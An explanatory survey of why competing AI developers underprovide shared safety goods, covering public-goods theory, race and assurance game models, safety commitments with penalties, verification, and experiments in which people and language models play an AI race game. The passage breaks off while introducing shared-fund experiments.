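# Sustaining cooperation on AI safety among competing developers and the public

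## Shared safety goods and why competitors underprovide them

A shared safety good is anything that lowers the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) for everyone, including those who did not help provide it. When a company publishes a way of catching its models in deception, its rivals can use the method too. When it reports an accident, others can avoid repeating it, and when it holds a model back for further tests, even people who have never bought its products are a little safer. Most shared safety goods would have to come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies compete for customers, investors and staff, and each would gain by leaving the others to provide these goods.

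Economists call this the problem of public goods. Nobody can be excluded from a public good, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A stable climate has both properties. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) compares such goods with three other kinds. An oil reserve is a private good, which has neither property. Ocean fish are a common good, since any fleet may go after them but each catch leaves fewer for the rest. A satellite network is a club good, since the owner can exclude anyone who does not pay but one more subscriber leaves no less for the others.

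The idea has spread well beyond economics. In September 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, issued a statement in Venice. According to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the global nature of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". The term fits the outcome, since nobody can be excluded from the benefits of a low risk of catastrophe. It fits the tools that produce this outcome less clearly, because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, an owner can stop others from using some of them.

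Published safety research is close to a textbook public good. Any number of people can use a paper, and its author cannot take it back. Before publication, the same result is a trade secret. Some safety research also makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues cite interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which can improve oversight but also enable riskier applications. A company or government that sees a strategic advantage in such a result has a reason to keep it secret.

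Incident reports have both properties once they are public, but whoever files them bears the embarrassment and legal exposure. Common tests, which developers run in the same way so that outsiders can compare the results, become more useful as more developers adopt them. However, if anyone trains a model on the questions, the test is spoiled for everyone.

Securing model weights is only partly a shared good. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. The owner has a commercial reason to guard them. The shared benefit is protection for people whom a thief could harm with a dangerous model, and who have no say in how well the owner guards it.

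Restraint in pace differs from the other shared safety goods because a developer supplies it by holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes "pacing the frontier" as slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up. Everyone benefits from the extra time, including a rival that uses it to pull ahead.

### Four developers and a shared fund

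Suppose four developers each have 10 units of money, which they can keep or put into a shared safety fund. Every unit in the fund doubles in value, and the four split the total equally, regardless of who contributed.

| Developers that give | Each giver ends with | Each free rider ends with | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | – | 80 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 70 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
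| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

Each unit given to the fund becomes two, but the giver gets back only half a unit. A developer that keeps its 10 units therefore ends up 5 better off than if it had given them, whatever the others do: it has 25 instead of 20 if all the others give, and 10 instead of 5 if none does. Benefiting from the fund without contributing is called free riding. If all four developers reason this way, they end up with 10 each, half of what they would have had if all had given. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

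In the lower rows of the table, if only two developers give, they break even, and a lone giver loses half its money. So even a developer that would like to contribute needs some idea of what the others will do.

More generally, if the fund multiplies contributions by *m* and splits them among *n* developers, each unit contributed returns *m* to the group and *m/n* to the giver. The dilemma exists whenever *m* is greater than 1 and *m/n* is less than 1 (here 2 and ½). A party with a large enough stake gets back more than it contributes, so it will contribute whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues, borrowing a term from the economist Mancur Olson, call parties in this position a "privileged group" and suggest that great powers might sometimes supply AI safety for this reason. Four developers of similar size are not obviously in that position.

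In the example, all the gains stay with the four, but real safety work mostly benefits outsiders, which makes the problem worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure because many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. This problem is separate from free riding. A developer with no rivals would have nobody to free ride on, but it could still spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders. Developers could also agree to stop free riding on one another and still leave outsiders' losses out of the agreement.

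### Reasons to pay anyway

Companies do have some private reasons to spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that offers one general-purpose AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots on it. Accidents such as bad advice damage an agency's reputation or bring a penalty, so the agencies are willing to train the model further themselves or pay the provider for extra safety training. The provider is assumed to bear no such losses directly, so its incentive to invest depends on what its customers will pay. But a safer model from the provider would also benefit the paying agency's competitors, so the agencies face a smaller version of the shared fund problem.

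Reputation also matters for the industry as a whole. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) sees a "classic free-rider problem" among self-interested frontier developers, but argues that they would all benefit from avoiding an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, because the whole industry could lose the public's trust after one disaster. This gives each company a real motive to prevent a disaster, but also a motive to want the *other* companies to be careful, since the industry's good name is a public good among its members.

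*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) is right that competition does not always reduce safety, and that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the result. These private incentives should be strongest for frequent, visible harms that customers can trace to a product, and weakest for a rare catastrophe whose damages no company could pay.

Good intentions do not remove the problem either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* also raises the "unilateralist's curse", in which the chance that someone does something harmful by mistake rises with the number of well-meaning parties acting independently on imperfect knowledge. If four developers each judge separately whether a dangerous kind of model is safe to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is, the chance that at least one releases it is about 34%.

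### Sums, best shots and weakest links

The community's benefit from the shared fund depends on total contributions, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods work differently. For some, the benefit depends on the smallest individual contribution (the weakest link), and for others on the largest (the best shot). Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three cases with a city's defence. The city's safety may depend on the total work of the wall's builders, on the wall's height at its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one.

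Under this rule, the four developers' fund pays out as though everyone had given only the smallest contribution. If all give 10, each still ends with 20. If one keeps its money, the fund pays nothing, so the free rider ends with 10 and the other three with nothing. A developer therefore no longer gains by free riding, but it loses its whole contribution if any other developer gives nothing. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate only if the others do.

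If the fund instead pays out as though everyone had given the *largest* contribution, one gift of 10 is enough. The giver ends with 20 and the other three with 30, and a second gift would add nothing. One of the four should therefore give, but each would prefer that someone else did.

Hirshleifer showed that underprovision is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and worse under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this ordering on people who moved in turn in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed it. Most real goods lie between the pure types, and Cornes (2007) extends the theory to "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, with Hirshleifer's types as the extreme cases.

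Varian's model makes it possible to see who free rides on whom. Party *i* values a working system at *vᵢ* and pays *cᵢ* for each unit of effort *xᵢ*, so that its expected payoff is

*P(F)·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ*

where *P* is the probability that the system works and *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts. Under the sum, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride on it. It also does too little, because it weighs its cost against its own benefit and not the group's. (In this simple model the best-shot case comes out the same way.) Under the minimum, nobody gains by exceeding the least careful party, so the one with the lowest ratio sets the ceiling for all. Any common level of effort below that ceiling, including zero, can also persist, since no party can improve matters alone. Where the parties' costs differ, adding more of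 them makes a system that depends on the sum more reliable and one that depends on the weakest link less so. Each newcomer may turn out to be the one with the least reason to care.

Safety research fits the best-shot rule fairly well, since one lab's published method can help all the others. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, classed the technical problem of making very advanced AI safe with asteroid defence, which a single capable country might well undertake in its own interest. It was considering government projects and assumed that no race was under way. Incident reports are closer to a sum, because each one adds a case to learn from. The security of model weights is a weakest-link good, because a thief who wants a dangerous model needs only one careless owner. Each new developer at the frontier therefore adds a possible target.

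Careless development is harder to classify. Avoiding it looks like a weakest-link good because one careless lab can harm everyone, and Blomquist and colleagues compare it to a disease that arises in one place and crosses borders. But a party that holds out in the weakest-link fund loses by doing so, while a developer that skips tests its rivals run may gain a lead. The economist Scott Barrett, whose scheme AI Impacts applied to AI, puts goods of this kind in a separate class called "mutual restraint", which includes the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on testing them. These goods need no financing, but agreements to supply them are hard to enforce. Pacing belongs in this class. It is as fragile as a weakest-link good, and the temptation to defect is as strong as in the original fund.

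Barrett's scheme also includes "coordination", such as common standards for automobiles, where enforcement is not a problem once enough parties take part. Common tests may belong in this class once developers have settled on them, but writing the tests takes effort from many parties and invites ordinary free riding. Standards can also help in the weakest-link case. In Varian's model, making parties pay for any failure, however careful they were, does not in general produce the right effort in that case. Making them pay only if they fell short of a set standard of care can, and it also gives everyone the same level of effort to aim at, out of the many possible.

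de Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, reviewed what had been written about such problems in AI and found the literature poorly grounded in the social science of collective action. As de Neufville (2021) explains in a summary of the review, the difficulty of a case depends on how far individual and group interests diverge, on whether the good is excludable or rivalrous, and on whether one actor or many must act. Interests are typically easiest to align when a good is excludable and non-rivalrous, because its suppliers can reserve it for those who pay. This suggests an obvious remedy for incident reports: share them only among companies that file their own. The price of turning a public good into a club good is that everyone outside the club stays unprotected.

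The review sorts solutions into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community concerned, and finds none of them sufficient for the whole range of problems. According to the review, racing could bring useful AI sooner, but it becomes dangerous when the interest in winning diverges from the general interest in safety.

### Who can contribute, and who can hold back

Companies control most of the goods directly, because they decide what to publish, what to report and when to release. But their employees can also give or withhold their labour and their knowledge of what happens inside the company. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) even counts some AI workers as geopolitical actors. Employees may also act from intrinsic motivation, doing something for its own sake or because it seems right, even when it is against the company's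 financial interest.

Governments, unlike companies, can make everyone contribute to safety. They can fund research, require reports and tests, and punish carelessness, though they may not choose to. Reis draws on theory that states often have incentives to rely on powerful corporations rather than constrain them. Governments also face the same problem among themselves that developers do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a country may hesitate over safety measures that slow its own industry if it believes other countries aren't adopting comparable ones, and no world government exists to require them everywhere.

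The public contributes as voters, customers and taxpayers. People can back, or refuse to back, rules that delay products they want, and they can take their business and trust elsewhere. Here too, each individual's share is tiny. A voter who spends a month studying AI policy gives up the whole month and has almost no effect on the outcome, so most people sensibly rely on shortcuts.

This is why the presentation of the issue matters. A *frame* presents an issue so that some considerations are more prominent than others. An *elite cue* is a signal from a party, official, executive or expert that people use to form their own opinion. Blomquist and colleagues expect that framing AI safety as a national security issue would bring it more attention and money, but would narrow the risks under consideration and complicate work with other countries. Even the phrase "global public good" might obscure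 the responsibility of the few companies and states that create most of the risk.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether all these parties can keep contributing. Game theorists work out what self-interested developers would do under stated assumptions, which identifies the conditions that matter but not whether they hold. Experimenters put volunteers into small races and shared-fund games and change one thing at a time, such as the players' group loyalties, the payments or how the game is described. These experiments can establish causes, but usually with stakes far below a developer's. Pollsters record what people say they would support, without those people having to give anything up. AI developers' written commitments, the 2026 attempts to slow frontier development and leaders' statements come from the actual parties under real pressure, but the cases are few and many causes operate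 at once. Older industries such as nuclear power and aviation provide decades of evidence on whether cooperation among competitors lasts, but their technologies only partly resemble AI.

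## Game models of competing AI developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose between building their next model safely, which is slow and expensive, and cutting corners. A payoff table lists what each combination of choices is worth to each developer, with A's payoff first in each cell. The numbers are only illustrative, but each covers everything the developer cares about, including its profits and its own losses in a disaster. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

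| | B is safe | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is safe | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A cuts corners | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

As with the shared fund, each developer does better by cutting corners whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other is careful, and 2 instead of 0 if the other cuts corners too. So both cut corners and get 2, when they could have had 4 each by being careful.

Now lower the payoff to a lone corner-cutter from 5 to 3, perhaps because customers distrust its product. This gives an assurance game.

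| | B is safe | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is safe | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A cuts corners | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

There are now two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which nobody gains by changing course alone: both developers are safe, or both cut corners.

Which outcome the developers reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will be safe with probability *p*, A expects a payoff of *4p* from being safe and *3p + 2(1 − p)*, or *p + 2*, from cutting corners. Being safe is better for A only if *4p > p + 2*, so *p* must be above 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of being safe will still cut corners, since it expects 2.6 from cutting corners and 2.4 from being safe. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation requires *p* to be above 2, which is impossible. Reassurance can therefore lead to cooperation in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma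 that is played once.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, generalised this calculation. Let *a* be the payoff when both cooperate, *b* the payoff to a lone cooperator, *c* the payoff to a lone defector and *d* the payoff when both defect. Cooperation is rational when

*pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d*

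In the assurance game above, *a* is 4, *b* is 0, *c* is 3 and *d* is 2. Each of the five factors corresponds to one term.

| Factor | Change that helps | Something that could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Developers are open about what they intend and do |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | Customers reward a careful company even if its rival is careless |
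| Low advantage | *c* falls | Fines and liability eat up the gains from cutting corners |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | Careless companies all lose sales or face penalties |

Changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the right direction lowers the threshold in the assurance game from 2/3 to 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust does not help until *a* exceeds *c*.

The factors also affect one another. If a fine makes defection less attractive, each company has more reason to expect the other to cooperate, so *p* rises as well. Askell and colleagues warn that both trust and distrust can reinforce themselves. They add that some forgiveness is useful, because a single misunderstanding could otherwise set off a lasting race. Close competition makes defection more tempting, since a company may then be able to take the lead by cutting back only slightly on safety.

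Cooperation is easier to sustain when the two developers play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Suppose each responds to any breach by cutting corners in every later round. Cooperating brings 4 every round, while a breach brings 5 once and 2 from then on. If each round has a chance *q* of being followed by another, cooperating is at least as good when *4 ≥ 5(1 − q) + 2q*, or *q ≥ 1/3*. But the threat of retaliation only works if each developer can see what the other did and no single round decides the whole race.

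### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The race ends when one team succeeds. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

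A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e = 0* the team does not mind who wins, and at *e = 1* it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill matters much more than anything a team can gain by skimping on precautions.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability *1/n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, the difference between *s* and *(1 − e)s*. However, with probability *1/n* it would have won anyway, and in that case it has only added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

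*s = μ/(en)*

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With more rivals, a team is less likely to have won anyway, so it bears less of the cost of its own carelessness.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x/(en − e + 1)*, again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks, but the strongest team still wins, so the danger is greatest when all the teams are weak.

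If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap between the top two, *Δ*, matters. Suppose the leader's safety level is *s* and the enmity between teams is *e*. To overtake the leader, the second team must lower its own safety to *s − Δ*, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *(1 − e)s*. The two payoffs are equal when *s = Δ/e*. If the leader were any safer than that, the second team would do better by overtaking it. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader therefore sets its safety at 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

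For *μ = 2*, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Capabilities each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. Adding teams always increases the risk in this table, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. For example, at *μ = 4* and *e = 0.5*, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to have low capability.

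Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to choose one safety level for every position it might be in. Once teams know their position, a weak one takes more risks, and a leader with a close rival drops its precautions. Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, but only when both *μ* and *e* are low. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the case where teams have no information, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. That is less plausible now that developers can compare their released models on the same tests.

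The teams in this model learn how strong their rivals are, but they cannot watch one another's precautions and respond, or make agreements. The model therefore does not show that transparency is dangerous in general. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can damage the trust an agreement would need.

### When carelessness spreads by imitation

The teams in Armstrong's model calculate their best choice exactly. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well. Developers race in pairs over several rounds towards a large prize, with smaller earnings along the way. A safe developer pays for precautions each round and moves at speed 1. A careless one avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed *v*, but if it never takes precautions, it loses all its gains with probability *r*.

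When the prize is near and much larger than the earnings along the way, those earnings hardly matter. Let the whole prize, won at the safe pace, be worth 1 per unit of time. Two safe developers share it and get 1/2 each. Two careless ones also share it, but they arrive *v* times as fast and keep their winnings with probability *1 − r*, so each gets *v(1 − r)/2*. Both are therefore better off safe if

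*r > 1 − 1/v*

This does not mean that safety will spread. A safe developer gets 1/2 against another safe one and nothing against a careless one, which reaches the prize first. A careless developer gets *v(1 − r)* against a safe rival and half of that against a careless one. If the two kinds of rival are equally common, the safe strategy does better on average only if 1/2 is more than *3v(1 − r)/2*, or

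*r > 1 − 1/(3v)*

In a large population, this is also the condition under which a single safe developer is more likely to convert a population of careless developers than a single careless developer is to convert a population of safe ones.

If careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, developers are collectively better off being safe once the risk exceeds 0.33, but those who imitate each other end up safe only when it exceeds 0.78. The first threshold comes from comparing a group where everyone is safe with one where everyone is careless, so nobody gets ahead by being careless. The second also accounts for pairs of one safe and one careless developer, in which the careless one takes the whole prize. Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone, where developers would all earn more by being safe but end up copying the careless ones.

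The payoffs at this speed show which kind of game the developers are in:

| Risk *r* | Both safe | Both careless | Lone careless | Lone safe | Safety pays if the rival is safe with probability above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0 | never pays |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | never pays |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 | 18% |

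The game is a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of 0.6 and becomes an assurance game at about 0.67. At 0.7, developers still need a lot of trust in each other to cooperate. The dilemma zone therefore contains both games, so a remedy such as reassurance may work in one part of it but fail in another.

More competitors widen the zone. With five teams, the lower limit stays at 0.33 but the upper one rises to 0.94, because a single careless team can beat all the safe ones. If the prize is very far off, regular earnings matter more than speed, and safe strategies usually do better. The chance of being caught also matters then, and developers may even be more cautious than is best for their earnings.

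"Collectively better" in this model means better for the developers. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster wipes out a safe rival's earnings too, and the two conditions for a near prize stayed the same. But the model leaves out harm to the public, so it can treat a 20% chance of disaster as acceptable in exchange for faster innovation. If it included that harm, safety would be better for society at much lower levels of risk. Developers would still not adopt it until the risk reached 0.78, so the true dilemma zone could be considerably wider.

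### Promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) found that penalizing every careless developer can discourage too much risk-taking. If the penalties are cheap and effective, they slow down careless developers even at low *r*, where the developers as a group gain from taking risks. A regulator may not know early on how risky a new technology is.

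The alternative in their model is a promise to be safe, which two developers can make before racing. It holds only if both accept. A developer that breaks it loses speed, and a partner that punishes the breach may lose some speed too. Developers that refuse to promise can take risks openly without penalty.

At low risk, these open risk-takers come to dominate the population. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, developers that promise, keep their word and punish cheats take over. At higher risks, most developers act safely without promising anything. The scheme works in the dilemma zone because the developers that make and enforce promises act safely only with partners that promise too. They cut corners against anyone else, so a developer gains no head start by refusing to promise.

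Penalties are essential to this result. When punishing a developer that breaks its promise slows the punisher just as much, some developers promise safety and then ignore it. A new kind of free rider also appears, which keeps its own promise but leaves the punishing to others. An outside institution can remove that problem by doing the punishing itself, and Han and colleagues found similar outcomes when it did. Both versions require someone to notice the breach. A public pledge with no penalty and no way to check it is much weaker than the commitments in the model.

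### Hidden progress and verification

Some newer models reach very different conclusions because they treat disaster differently in the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Any safety work that slows a country down makes it less secure, so both countries do as little of it as possible. This result follows almost directly from the formula for security, which leaves out the risk of disaster. The model therefore describes leaders who fear losing to a rival much more than they fear an accident.

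In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster. The race has no finish line, so it can go on forever.

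Each firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate *α*, and shrink with its rival's, at a smaller rate *β*. What happens depends on the hazard of racing, which the model summarises in a single rate:

- Below *(1 − g)(α − β)*, lasting restraint from a tied start is not an equilibrium.
- Between this value and *(1 − g)α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above *(1 − g)α*, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

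The lower limit is the extra profit growth when both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety. The upper limit is what one firm gains by speeding up while its rival's speed stays the same. For *g = 0.5*, *α = 2* and *β = 1*, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In one example, the hazard is 0.9. From a tied start, racing is worth about 0.34 to each firm and pacing is worth 0.40. But if a leader with a small advantage slows down and its rival keeps racing, the leader gets slightly less than if it had raced from the start. This is much like the assurance game, except that each firm can react to the other.

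Faster progress in safety and more patience about future profits both make pacing easier to sustain. If a firm's internal progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, the firm can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of hazard, provided the hazard never rises above the upper limit, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Pacing cannot survive any delay at low hazards, but it can survive a delay of any length above the upper limit. Joint racing remains an equilibrium even where pacing can survive, so openness can make pacing possible but does not ensure it.

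*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the leading developer's incentives. A leader that doesn't know how close its rival is has a reason to deploy early. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can wait and put safety first. The paper's suggestions for monitoring include tracking computing hardware and conducting independent safety audits.

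This result is closer to that of Armstrong and colleagues than the apparent contradiction suggests, because in their model too, a leader that knows its lead is at least *e* chooses total safety. Learning a rival's position reduces the pressure to cut safety only if the rival is far away. Monitoring is more useful when it also reveals conduct, because a developer can then make its own restraint depend on its rival's.

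Even good monitoring may only work for a while. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) combines a model of how quickly AI might advance with a game between two parties at a scheduled review of their agreement. To deter a secret advance, the threat of detection has to outweigh the future gain, and there has to be enough time left to respond. The only drawback of monitoring included in the game is the resources it uses, not the security risk of letting a rival look inside one's laboratories, which companies and governments may object to most.

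### One winner, fixed payoffs, single minds

The older models rely heavily on the assumption of a single winner. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first powerful AI determines the whole outcome, and in Han and colleagues' model a careless developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival. Askell and colleagues point out that companies entering a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. In that case, developers would have less reason to rush. They also consider a perpetual race, in which the pressure remains as long as being ahead is worth something and the gap is small. The hidden-progress model, which has no finish line, shows that racing can persist without a final prize.

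Payoffs can also change. Drug companies gain from being early too, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. Laws can thus move an industry from one payoff table to the other. Beliefs can do the same, since a developer acts on the risk it perceives, and Han and colleagues suggest that rhetoric about the race could itself affect the outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models whether two countries would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It treats the cost of a misaligned system as given and leaves differing beliefs about that cost for later work. Nobody has measured *r*, *μ* or the hazard rate for frontier AI, so the formulas are more useful for identifying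 what raises or lowers risk than for estimating its size.

The results also depend on which strategies a model includes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which people played a version of the Han race, notes that earlier models often left out conditionally careless strategies, such as starting out careless and then copying the rival. Real companies can also be partly safe, or fall short without meaning to, and their rivals may be unable to tell which.

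Finally, the models treat each company or country as a single actor with one set of goals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges that a ruling party may aim to stay in power rather than serve its country. Inside a company, investors may want speed while employees refuse to work on something they consider reckless, and a new chief executive could quickly change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues often assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit, though they don't find this plausible. They also warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, because a developer that expects its rivals to act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma has a good reason to do the same.

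## Experiments on races and shared funds

In the models above, the modeller decides both what the players can win and how they choose. Fernández Domingos and Han ran an experiment with a race based on the Han model, in which they set the prizes but let real people choose. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished.

### A race between two players

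Each participant ran an imaginary company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe and then saw the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more money immediately. Against a rival who chose Safe, Unsafe earned 2.4 units and Safe earned 1; against a rival who chose Unsafe, they earned 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

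Choosing Unsafe could hurt a player only at the end of the race, when the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced a 30% risk. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but losers faced none.

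Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither was confirmed. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had expected more Safe choices at 90%. The researchers had also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

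The researchers added the 10% group after seeing these results. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which was significantly more than the others in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that controlled for players' backgrounds. The groups are also hard to compare because they played months apart, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group.

The rules of the game make the first failure less surprising. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win by half a step. Even in the 90% group, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback. The player can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if both players are safe throughout. The expected payoff in the 60% group is 103 units, so the two groups hardly differed for someone who planned to choose Unsafe only once. They differed much more if both players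 chose Unsafe in every round, when each could expect 27 units in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. In the 10% group, each could expect 61 units from doing the same, slightly more than from mutual safety, so those players did not face a real dilemma.

### Copying the rival

The main findings come from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not registered in advance, so the findings are more likely to be flukes. Their regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival had chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of about 0.6). For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, this means a 65% chance of choosing Unsafe.

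The size of this effect is somewhat uncertain. In the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered, the coefficient was only 0.28 and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). That model gives each pair of players its own baseline, so part of the larger estimate may come from pairs that were careless throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading the results as the causal effect of one round's choice on the next.

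The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This was barely significant (p = 0.048) in a version of the analysis that accounted for the player's first choice, and not significant in one that didn't (p = 0.113). In simpler versions, players further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The game also gave trailing players a special reason to take risks, since a player who stayed behind could not suffer a setback, whereas a real company in second place can still suffer from a disaster it causes.

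More importantly for shared safety goods, the risk fell entirely on the player who took it. A careless player could beat a rival but could not cause a disaster for both, and neither player could pay to make the other safer. The experiment therefore tests whether people cut corners when competing, but it provides little evidence about whether they would contribute to a shared good.

A different kind of experiment gives some idea of how far rivalry can push people. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 participants bid for a prize of 100 points in an auction where both bidders pay but only the higher one wins. Someone who has bid 95 against a rival's 100 loses 95 by stopping, but only 5 by winning at 105. The rival then faces the same choice. About a third of the pairs consisted of two people, and the rest of a person and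 an AI agent. Over 30 rounds, the median pair's average price was 50 points, but 14.2% of pairs averaged more than the prize was worth. Only 14.9% of the human pairs finished with both players in profit, sometimes by taking turns to win with low bids. Prices fell with experience, but AI developers may have fewer chances to learn than the participants did.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the AI race game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. These results are not evidence about companies, because a model playing for points has no investors, staff or legal liability, and its choices can depend heavily on the prompt. Instructions about how much risk the company's executive likes could raise a model's Unsafe choices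 by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. When Pham and colleagues checked a small Qwen model that was not among the seven, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of play only 22% of the time.

### Why contributions decline

Shared-fund games directly test how much people give. In the usual version, four people receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a fund. Every token in the fund pays each person 0.4 tokens, so in the earlier formula *m* is 1.6 and *m/n* is 0.4.

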